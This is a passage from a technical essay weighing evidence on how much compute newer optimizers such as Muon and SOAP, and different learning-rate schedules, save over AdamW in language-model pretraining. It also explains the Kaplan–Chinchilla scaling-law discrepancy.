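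Kasimbeg and colleagues found an average saving in training time of 28 percent, a 1.39× speedup. They used the geometric mean of the time ratios and treated a missed target as a finish at the time limit. ResNet-50 therefore counts as a tie, and without it the average saving is about 32 percent. An unreliable method can also score well on this measure. CASPR Adaptive had the third-best average saving, although it earned valid times on only four of the eight workloads.

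None of the workloads is language-model pretraining, and Muon was not among the entries. The closest workload is the translation Transformer, where Shampoo saved only 7 percent and the fastest entry needed less than half of Shampoo's time. The 28 percent saving is good evidence that better optimizers can beat a well-tuned baseline in wall-clock time, but it is a poor estimate of what they save in pretraining.

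Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not use a decaying learning rate, won under the self-tuning rule. It was the only entry to beat the self-tuning baseline, scoring 0.8542 against 0.8194 and training about 8 percent faster. It was also about 10 percent faster than the external-tuning baseline, which had five tuning trials, on the seven workloads that both completed. An externally tuned version came second to Shampoo with a score of 0.7077, and its average saving of 26.6 percent was nearly the same as Shampoo's. MLCommons first announced a score of only 0.48 for this version, so older accounts show a wider margin for Shampoo.

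Shampoo's first place was fairly robust. When Schneider removed one workload at a time, Shampoo lost the lead only without the molecular task, where it had saved the most time. Results on individual workloads were noisier. On ResNet-50, the baseline and Shampoo each reached the target in at least one of their five repetitions but missed it in most, so with only one search, either could have reached the target by luck.

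Timing also depended on software. The organizers supported two frameworks, PyTorch and JAX, and found speed gaps of up to 60 percent between them on the same calculation. Optimizing both brought most of the gaps down to 12 percent or less. In an ordinary paper, where one person writes the new optimizer and takes the baseline from a library, such differences can go unnoticed.

Scoring took about 49,000 hours on the eight-chip machines. To reduce the computing time, Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed dropping the variants, shortening the time limits and repeating each search three times instead of five. They also suggested adding a language model. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists the workloads and V100 chips used in the first competition. An issue in the project's tracker, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms, concerns a "v2" time budget for self-tuning, which suggests that the developers have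 been working on a revision.

### A checklist for claimed speedups

Most papers on optimizers don't use AlgoPerf, so readers have to check the comparison themselves.

1. Look for the search space of every method, including the baseline. The best values should lie well inside the ranges. If AdamW did best at the highest learning rate in its range, a higher one might have done better still.
2. Count the trials per method. *DeepOBS* (2019), an earlier benchmark, recommends the same computational budget for all methods, especially when some have more settings than others. A baseline with settings from an older paper has had no trials on the new task.
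3. Compare the schedule lengths. Each method's schedule should fit its own run, and the baseline should have a chance to reach the same result in a shorter one.
4. Use the loss at the end of training, because a lead halfway through may not last.
5. Ask how many seeds the researchers used and whether the gain exceeds the spread between them. When the number of trials is small, they should repeat the whole search with new seeds, because the search itself is a matter of luck.
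6. Check the wall-clock time, measured on the same hardware with equally well-optimized software.
7. Check the operations needed to reach the same loss, including those the optimizer itself performs. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, notes that tokens, steps, time and memory can each favor a different optimizer.

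## What newer optimizers save, and whether the saving lasts at scale

In published comparisons with AdamW, Muon's compute multiplier ranges from about 1.1× to 2×. Part of the range comes from unequal tuning, and the rest depends on batch size, run length and model size. Model size matters most for effective compute, because nearly all the comparisons use models far smaller than the ones developers sell.

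AdamW moves each weight by the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where m and v are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are usually large therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are small. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, but most weights sit in large matrices whose gradients are correlated along rows and columns. Muon averages the gradients of a whole matrix into a matrix M, which factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of the update along each. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so every direction gets a step of the same size. It approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. SOAP keeps running averages of how the gradient's rows and columns correlate, rotates the gradient into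 coordinates where those correlations nearly vanish, takes an Adam step there and rotates the step back. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that SOAP is identical to AdamW if the rotation changes nothing.

AdamW stores two extra numbers in memory for each weight, Muon stores one, and SOAP uses much more memory than AdamW.

### Four measurements

The best-known figure comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which tells users of its platform that Muon is twice as sample-efficient as Adam. The claim is based on *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), in which Liu, Su and colleagues added weight decay to Muon and rescaled its updates to the typical size of AdamW's, so that the same learning rate would suit both. They then trained models with each optimizer at several scales, using the best split of compute between model size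 and training data, and fitted a power law to each set of results. Muon needed 51.9% as many operations as AdamW to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.93×.

The scaling runs used roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. Liu and colleagues then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 5.7 trillion tokens. That took about 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, a hundred times more than the largest scaling runs. Moonlight did well on a general-knowledge test compared with other developers' models trained with similar compute, which is good evidence that Muon works at that scale. But those models also differed in data and architecture, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much compute Muon saves there.

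*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* gives a much smaller gain, the 1.11× to 1.18× worked out earlier. For the paper, the company Essential AI trained models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters on web text and Python code. It did a fine search of the settings at 100 million parameters, checked them at 500 million, ran a smaller search at 1 billion and reused those results for the larger models. To reach a loss of 3.2, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon at 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so those 2 billion tokens are a larger share of its run. But large models pass 3.2 earlier in training than small models do, and a lead at that stage may not last.

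*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compares 11 optimizers on about 2,900 models of 124 million to 720 million parameters, which took roughly 30,000 chip-hours to train. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS gave the best results, ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS also reduces noise in the gradient. The researchers tuned each optimizer at a run length of around 20 tokens per parameter and mostly kept those settings for longer runs. On the smallest model with small batches, Liu and colleagues' version of Muon had the lowest loss after 1 billion tokens, but in longer runs AdEMAMix took the lead and AdamW moved up to second. The paper ranks the optimizers by final loss, so its results don't translate directly into a compute multiplier.

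*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* has the most thorough tuning of the four. It compared ten optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if the validation loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this in full for models up to about 500 million parameters, then fitted formulas to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion. They converted differences in loss into multipliers using a curve fitted to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data.

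In that study, Muon's multiplier fell from up to 1.4× on the smallest models to about 1.3× on the next sizes and 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size. There, the gain no longer showed up in benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten tests and Muon averaged 66.98.

| Study | Parameters | Tuning | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | scaling runs up to about 10²¹ FLOP | shared learning rate and weight decay | 1.93× |
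| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 0.1–4 billion | fine search at 0.1 billion, smaller search at 1 billion | 1.11–1.18× |
| Semenov and colleagues | 0.12–0.72 billion | each optimizer, mostly at one run length | depends on batch size and run length |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | 0.13–1.2 billion | each optimizer, with predicted settings at 1.2 billion | 1.4× falling to 1.1× |

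### Why the results disagree

Liu and colleagues' figure is the highest, and their baseline is the easiest to question. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* criticizes them for giving both optimizers the same learning rate and weight decay, and for using checkpoints from the middle of training. The two studies also differ in how they split compute between model size and data, so tuning may not explain the whole gap between 1.93× and 1.4×.

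Errors outside the optimizer can also weaken a baseline. The original Sophia experiments used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but their data loader didn't fully shuffle the training text, so AdamW's best learning rate was much lower than it would be on properly shuffled text. With full shuffling, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

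Batch size seems to explain most of the disagreement over whether Muon or AdEMAMix is better. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text, and the variance of that noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. AdEMAMix and MARS reduce noise by averaging, so they should help most when batches are small. Semenov and colleagues ran their most heavily tuned experiments with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, and Muon beat MARS in those experiments. A few chips can run small batches efficiently, but a larger cluster needs large batches to keep every chip busy.

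Semenov and colleagues trained 720-million-parameter models with batches of 1 million tokens, and MARS and AdEMAMix still led. The remaining difference may come from their learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found the best values for similar models between 0.004 and 0.008, and also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors.

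Muon's performance also depends on the version. Semenov and colleagues compared the original, which did not apply weight decay to some of its weights, with Liu and colleagues' newer version, which was much better at every size tested. Older results for "Muon" may therefore be a poor guide to the optimizer that developers now use.

Run length changes the ranking among the newer optimizers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, Muon was best with 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it at 160. At 320 tokens per parameter, SOAP beat Muon on models of 130 million and 300 million parameters. All three beat AdamW by more as the amount of data grew. Liu and colleagues tested only about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and many developers now use far more.

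### Large batches and the cost of each step

Large training runs use very large batches to spread the work over thousands of chips. Meta used about 16 million tokens per step for Llama 3.1 405B. Beyond a certain batch size, adding tokens no longer reduces the number of steps in proportion, so training takes more tokens in total. Essential AI trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens and found that Muon kept more of its efficiency than AdamW at large batch sizes. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the ratio of tokens AdamW needed to tokens Muon needed either rose with batch size or stayed level. Muon's saving could therefore grow with the size of a training run if developers use larger batches in larger runs, even if the saving is constant at a fixed batch size.

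Khona and colleagues tested this at a larger scale than any of the four studies. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion, of which 8 billion were active, on data subsets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Training 8 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, over 30 times more than the longest 1.2-billion-parameter run in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, and they kept their token efficiency with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's declined.

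Mixture-of-experts models suit large-batch training. If a model with 512 experts sends each token to 6 of them, an average expert receives 6/512 of the batch, or about 1.2 million tokens out of 100 million. Most of the parameters therefore train at a moderate batch size, but the weights that all tokens share still train on the full 100 million.

The size of the advantage that Khona and colleagues report is uncertain for two reasons. First, they transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical size of the updates, and between batch sizes by doubling the learning rate when the batch grows fourfold. That is a reasonable way to avoid dozens of compute-intensive runs, but AdamW might have done better with its own search at each batch size. Second, standard SOAP was unstable at these batch sizes because its rotation lagged behind the current gradients, so their good SOAP results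 come from a modified version that updates the rotation at every step.

Muon's extra computation reduces the saving. It runs once per step whatever the batch size, so its share of the work shrinks as batches grow. The actual slowdown depends on how well developers divide the work among the chips. Llama 3.1 405B trained for about a million steps over the 67 days calculated earlier, or just under 6 seconds per step. *Dion* (2025), which introduces a competing optimizer, estimates that Muon's update for one group of weight matrices would take about 24 seconds per step at that scale, because existing software made many chips repeat the same calculation. An earlier theoretical estimate put the overhead at 0.5 percent, assuming no repetition. NVIDIA, the chipmaker where Khona and colleagues work, has since reported only a very small loss of training speed from Muon on two large models, one of them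 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A well-engineered system seems able to keep most of the saving.

### Constant factors and exponents

From the formula for f(C) given earlier, the multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂), where γ₁ is AdamW's exponent and γ₂ is the new optimizer's. It therefore stays constant only if the two exponents are equal. For every thousandfold increase in computation, the multiplier grows 1.9-fold if the new optimizer's exponent is 10 percent larger than AdamW's, and falls by a factor of 2.2 if it is 10 percent smaller.

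In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, Muon's advantage over AdamW falls from 1.4× to 1.1× as models grow from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of model size, so it rises about 85-fold over that range. The decline therefore implies that the exponent relating loss to computation is about 5 percent smaller for Muon than for AdamW. If the trend continued, Muon would lose its whole advantage at about 3 billion parameters. The study's own scaling laws, fitted to 16 runs, also predict that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

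Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, give a strong reason to distrust such predictions. They trained more than 250 models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW, Muon, SOAP, Shampoo and Scion, a relative of Muon. They fitted the standard law, L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, to each optimizer separately, then refitted it with a different run left out each time. The constants varied widely, with AdamW's A at 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, and Shampoo's B at 96 with a standard deviation of 973.

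This happens because a change in one constant can offset a change in another. For example, lowering α from 0.49 to 0.46 and A from 4,966 to about 2,770 leaves the size term A/N^α the same at 300 million parameters. The term changes by only about 5 percent at 50 million and 1.5 billion, the two ends of the tested range, and adjusting the other constants can offset part of that change. It is therefore hard to tell from the tested models which version is right, but at a trillion parameters the size terms would differ by more than a quarter.

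Separate fits can give misleading loss floors. Volkova and colleagues' fits gave a floor of 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, so with enough computation Muon would win by a growing margin. The separate fits in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, described earlier, gave AdamW the lower floor, so AdamW would eventually win. Because these predictions conflict, neither deserves much weight.

Their alternative is to fit A, α, B, β and E on AdamW's runs alone, then keep those constants for every other optimizer and fit just two numbers for each:

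L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

Here ρ_N is the optimizer's parameter efficiency and ρ_D its data efficiency, both relative to AdamW. An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 gets as much from one token as AdamW gets from two. If ρ_N is below 1, the model performs like a slightly smaller model trained with AdamW.

A model of size N trained on D tokens with the new optimizer matches an AdamW model of size ρ_N N trained on ρ_D D tokens. Under the 6ND formula, the AdamW run needs ρ_N ρ_D times as many operations. This ratio is the compute multiplier at every scale if each optimizer uses its best split between model size and data. The table gives the fitted values for models in the style of Llama and of OLMo 2, an open language model.

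| Optimizer | OLMo: ρ_N | OLMo: ρ_D | OLMo: product | Llama: ρ_N | Llama: ρ_D | Llama: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.41 ± 0.08 | 1.4 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.73 ± 0.09 | 1.6 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 ± 0.13 | 1.1 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 1.75 ± 0.13 | 1.7 |

In both families nearly all the benefit is in data efficiency. Muon's gain differs greatly between them, although the same team tuned it the same way. The families differ in architecture and training text, so a multiplier for Muon depends on the model recipe and dataset as well as the optimizer. The products should also be treated with caution because all the runs used at least 30 tokens per parameter, which may be far from the best split of compute between model size and training tokens.

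The shared law predicts new runs better than separate fits do. When Volkova and colleagues fitted both to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared law cut the error by more than half. But it fits the existing runs less closely. Its fit error for Muon was 7 × 10⁻⁵ on the Llama-style models and 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the OLMo-style ones, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for a separate fit. The shared law has only two constants per optimizer, so it may be missing a real dependence on scale.

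One sign of this is that the saving shrinks with more training data under the law, whereas it grew in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*. With Muon's OLMo factors and the published AdamW constants, a model of 1 billion parameters would need 1.85 times as many tokens with AdamW as with Muon at 30 tokens per parameter, but 1.64 times as many at 200. The saving shrinks because Muon's slightly lower parameter efficiency matters more when data is plentiful.

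The theory behind the law also doesn't settle whether the exponents are equal. Volkova and colleagues analyze a much simpler problem, finding the minimum of a bowl-shaped function, and show that the loss splits into a floor, a size term and a term for the number of steps. In that problem a faster optimizer changes the exponent of the last term, from ω for plain gradient descent to ω + 1 for an accelerated version. To recover a shared exponent, they assume that the theoretical loss maps onto the measured one through a power that can differ between optimizers. A shared exponent is therefore an assumption that works fairly well up to 1.5 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that SGD and AdamW scale alike also supports it, although neither is a matrix-based optimizer.

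When Volkova and colleagues refitted the OLMo-style runs using training time on a machine with eight H100 chips instead of tokens, SOAP's factor fell from 2.57 to 1.44, Scion's from 1.99 to 1.26 and Muon's from 2.08 to 1.01. Muon's ρ_N rose to 1.22 in the same fit, so part of its advantage moved into the size term, and the 1.01 doesn't mean Muon saved no time. Volkova and colleagues stress that these figures depend heavily on the implementation.

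### Attempts to stop the gain from shrinking

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, argue that weight decay causes the decline. Modern Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model, so changing the length of many weight matrices without changing their direction barely affects the loss. Length does affect how far an update turns a matrix. For example, a sideways step of length 1 turns a matrix of length 100 by about 0.01 radians and one of length 50 by about 0.02. Weight decay keeps the matrices short and so indirectly controls how fast their directions change. In a simplified model of training, this rate depends mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

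Their method, Hyperball, sets the rate directly. Instead of using weight decay, it keeps each matrix at its initial length, R. At each step it scales the update from Muon or Adam to length ηR, where η is the learning rate, subtracts it from the weights, and rescales the result to length R. Embeddings and some other weights keep an ordinary Adam update, since their lengths carry information.

On models of 1.2 billion parameters trained with 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, Muon with weight decay needed about 10 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, as in the earlier study. Muon with Hyperball saved 20 to 30 percent, and its advantage grew with run length. Wen and colleagues also tested a 130-million-parameter model with budgets from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate separately for each budget, and Hyperball had the lower loss at every budget.

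Hyperball also keeps the best learning rate more stable. Across models of 4 to 512 layers, the best value varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. This stability matters because a full search takes too much compute at large scale, so developers transfer settings from small models. Essential AI calculated that trying 64 combinations on a 3.7-billion-parameter model would have taken nearly 820,000 chip-hours, close to 30 percent of the chip-hours used to train the far larger DeepSeek-V3. If the best settings change with model size, an optimizer can look worse at scale than it is. Qiu and colleagues found that gains from matrix-based optimizers can disappear when the settings are scaled incorrectly.

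Something similar may have happened in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*. After the first round of tuning, its researchers retuned four settings for AdamW but only the learning rate for Muon, because Muon's other settings had seemed insensitive to scale. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. Muon's predicted settings could have been further off, which would explain part of the decline, though no published run tests this directly.

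The larger tests of Hyperball are less conclusive. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.04 below the AdamW baseline, but the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand. At a loss near 3 and a scaling exponent of 0.05, that gap would be equivalent to about 1.3× the compute. On a public benchmark based on a small language model, Muon reached the target loss in 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, while Hyperball cut Adam's steps from 5,625 to 4,875.

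Weight decay can easily produce an apparent gain, as a related proposal shows. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compares Muon's usual constant weight decay with a scaled version on small mixture-of-experts models. The scaled version reached the same validation loss in fewer steps, and the benefit was generally larger for bigger models and longer runs. Both versions used a weight decay of 0.1, copied from large training runs.

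Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison with each method tuned separately. When the two methods shared one setting, scaled weight decay lowered the loss by 0.035 bits per byte, worth 1.52× in compute. After Xin tuned learning rate and weight decay jointly for each method, the gap fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, or 1.03×. The remaining advantage was real, since it appeared in all four paired runs at the smallest size, and it grew with model size. The best product of learning rate and weight decay also rose with size for both methods, so a value that suits a small model is too low for a large one.

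Xin's models had only 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, so a 1.03× gain that grows with size could still become important. But the result makes Hyperball's promising 20 to 30 percent saving less certain, because Wen and colleagues took their weight-decay baselines from the earlier study. A joint search over learning rate and weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters would show how much of the saving remains.

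### What developers of large models report

By 2026 several developers had adopted Muon for large models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* described Kimi K2, which uses a variant called MuonClip, as a notable exception among large training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. It credits Muon with a gain of about 2×, but that figure comes from Liu and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

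Moonshot AI measured the 2× figure itself, for a method that it helped develop and uses in its products. The figure may be right for Moonshot's recipe, since Volkova and colleagues also found about 2× on one family of models. But Moonshot has an interest in the result, and it measured the saving in runs much smaller than Kimi K2. To confirm the saving at full size, a company would have to train a second frontier model with a well-tuned AdamW, which would cost more than the saving is worth.

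Several companies that spend large sums on training runs have independently chosen Muon, and they have good reason to avoid an optimizer that makes a run worse. Their choice suggests that Muon is at least as good as AdamW at large scale, contrary to the extrapolation that predicted it would be slightly worse at 7 billion parameters. It doesn't show how large the compute multiplier is, since a developer might choose Muon for its lower memory use or its tolerance of large batches.

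### Whether the gain survives fine-tuning

A lower pretraining loss is useful only if the model is also better after later training. Li and colleagues found that AdamW's models overtake Muon's after fine-tuning once there is enough pretraining data. They also compared the two optimizers on models of 30 million to 600 million parameters. At 40 tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank as models grew. This agrees with *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, and it comes from a separate team that ran its own broad search over settings. Muon's models also forgot more of their pretraining than AdamW's did, and the difference widened with size. Both trends help explain why AdamW catches up with less data per parameter in larger models.

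The optimizer used for fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause Muon's disadvantage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models trained with Muon using both Muon and AdamW, and neither was consistently better. Their theoretical analysis suggests that the disadvantage has a limit. In their simplified model, predictions after one step of gradient descent became more robust relative to Muon's as the amount of data grew, but the ratio between them approached a limit of 3π/8, or about 1.18.

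Large models may be trained past the point where AdamW catches up with Muon. For Li and colleagues' largest models, that point came at only 10 tokens per parameter on mathematical questions. Moonlight was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, or about 356 per parameter, even counting the inactive ones. If the pattern held at that scale, Muon's multiplier for the finished model could be below 1 despite a clear saving in pretraining. However, Li and colleagues only tested models of up to 600 million parameters, and mixture-of-experts models such as Moonlight may behave differently.

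## Learning-rate schedules and the dispute between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

Developers can change the learning-rate schedule without changing the optimizer, so schedules are a separate possible source of savings. Direct comparisons find differences of a few percent among the standard schedules. A badly chosen schedule in the experiments behind the Kaplan scaling law had a larger, indirect effect. It was one reason that this influential law advised developers, from 2020 to 2022, to build models that were too large for their training data.

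### The common schedules

Nearly every schedule starts with a warmup, usually a linear increase to the peak rate. The warmup helps because AdamW's running averages are based on very few gradients at first, so large steps can make training unstable. Later the rate usually falls, because at a constant rate the noise in each batch's gradient would keep the weights fluctuating around good values.

In cosine decay, the rate t steps after warmup, with T steps of decay in total, is

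η(t) = η_max × (1 + cos(πt/T))/2

where η_max is the peak. The rate is at 85 percent of its peak a quarter of the way through, 50 percent at the halfway point and 15 percent at three quarters. Older recipes used a straight-line decline or made the rate proportional to 1/√t. The drawback of cosine decay is that the developer must choose T in advance. A run that stops early ends with the rate still high, and a run that continues past T has almost no learning rate left.

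Two newer methods avoid this commitment. Warmup-stable-decay holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final stretch, so the developer can decide late when to finish. Schedule-free averaging never lowers the rate. It uses a running average of the weights as the finished model, which cancels much of the jitter. Schedule-Free AdamW, which won under AlgoPerf's self-tuning rule, works this way. Hägele and colleagues reported in 2024 that a constant rate with several short decays, or with weight averaging, could reproduce the results of many separate cosine runs with less compute.

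### What direct tests find

Gundlach and colleagues compared inverse square-root, linear and cosine decay, each after a linear warmup, on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each ablation. The schedules differed by less than 5 percent in training efficiency, which corresponds to a compute multiplier below 1.05×.

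All three schedules lower the learning rate, so this result compares shapes of decay and doesn't measure the benefit of decay itself. The target was also the very easy loss of 5.3 described earlier, and a small model that stops there may gain little from taking smaller steps at the end of training.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, compared training with and without learning-rate decay at budgets of up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget they trained seven model sizes with a cosine schedule that reached 1 percent of the peak rate at the end of the budget. Decay substantially lowered the best achievable loss, and the benefit grew with the budget. With decay, the loss also seemed to fall faster as computation increased. If that continues at larger scales, a test on a tiny model would understate the gain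 from decay.

This gain is not new, however. The original Transformer used a decaying learning rate in 2017, and GPT-3 used cosine decay in 2020. A developer who switches from one decaying schedule to another can expect only the few percent gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, at least at small scale.

Schedules that don't depend on run length save compute in research. One run at a constant rate gives a usable result at every compute budget along the way, while cosine decay needs a separate run for each budget. Porian and colleagues' experiments took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP with a constant rate and 2.99 × 10²⁰ with cosine decay. A constant rate therefore roughly halves the compute needed for a scaling study, but it doesn't reduce the operations in the final training run.

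### Two rules for dividing a compute budget

Under the formula C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best split, researchers train models of several sizes with the same number of operations and pick the size with the lowest loss. They repeat this at many budgets and fit a power law, N ∝ C^a, to the best sizes. The best number of tokens, D, must then grow as C^(1 − a).

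Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that the optimal model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for the amount of data. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute makes the model 5.4 times larger and trains it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, without which the exponent was 0.88. According to Porian and colleagues, the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

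Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both exponents should be about 0.5, so with ten times the compute, the model and the number of training tokens should each be about 3.2 times larger. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives roughly 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had less than a tenth as many parameters, trained on about 12 times as many tokens, and outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

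### Why the exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had planned each run for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, with 3,000 steps of warmup and a cosine decay to zero. They estimated the loss at smaller budgets by measuring it partway through the run. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the best run length never exceeded 10 billion tokens. By then, a cosine schedule planned for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so the short runs in the comparison had almost no decay. Kaplan's team had tested several schedules and found that they hardly affected the results, but only for models trained to convergence.

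Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs. They first closely imitated the 2020 setup, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected its features one after another. The table shows the exponent a after each correction, on two web-text datasets.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
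| Counting the last layer's operations | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup scaled to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cosine decay matched to each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, constant rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest change came from counting the operations in the last layer, which turns the model's internal result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer is large even in a small model, so leaving it out would reduce the parameter count of Porian and colleagues' smallest model from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, but that of their largest by only 8 percent.

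Leaving out the last layer can raise the measured exponent even when nothing about the models changes. Suppose the best model size and the best amount of data grow in proportion, and both rise 174-fold between those two models. Computation then rises by a factor of 174², or about 30,000, and the exponent is 0.5. Without the last layer, the recorded model size rises about 2,500-fold and the recorded computation about 430,000-fold, so the exponent comes out as log 2,500 / log 430,000, or 0.60.

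The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At small compute budgets the best run length was close to or below that figure, so small models spent most of their training at a learning rate that was still rising and needed extra tokens to get past the warmup. This made the best amount of data look too high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as the budget increased. When Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, the best run was always at least five times as long as its warmup.

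Matching the cosine decay to each budget moved the exponent by only 0.03, although this is the correction that follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and β₂, the AdamW setting that controls how slowly its running average of squared gradients decays, changed the exponent more. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned these settings on small models, fitted formulas to predict good values at larger sizes, and reached an exponent of about 0.5 with a constant learning rate.

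Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore partly right, if "schedule" includes warmup. Porian and colleagues take the hypothesis to be about decay and reject it in that form. In their results, decay had a large and growing effect on the loss but hardly changed the best ratio of data to parameters.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embeddings as parameters. Many models use the same weights for the embedding table and the last layer, so this is largely the omission that Porian and colleagues found. Pearce and Song estimated from the Chinchilla model sizes that embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million. Assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' law was correct, they then generated artificial loss curves for 20 models in the 2020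 size range and counted parameters and computation without embeddings. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the 2022 constants and 0.78 with the later refit, both close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the schedule mattered less. With a tuned learning rate, the exponent was 0.49 with no decay, 0.46 with one cosine run per model and 0.49 with cosine runs at six lengths per model. Matching the decay to the run length therefore raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas it should have fallen according to Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation.

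Both teams found that the main error was in the counting, but they disagree about whether it explains the whole discrepancy. Pearce and Song recover the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported after their batch-size correction. Porian and colleagues point out that this leaves the uncorrected exponent of 0.88 unexplained, and they attribute the difference to warmup. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because their experiments used roughly a thousand times more computation than Pearce and Song's. Their experiments were still far smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues', but the extrapolation is supported by their tuned fit, which predicts a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's budget.

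All these errors shrink in larger models, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the total, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss depends less on exact settings. The 2020 rule fitted its own small experiments well, and it hurt performance only when developers applied it to much larger training runs.

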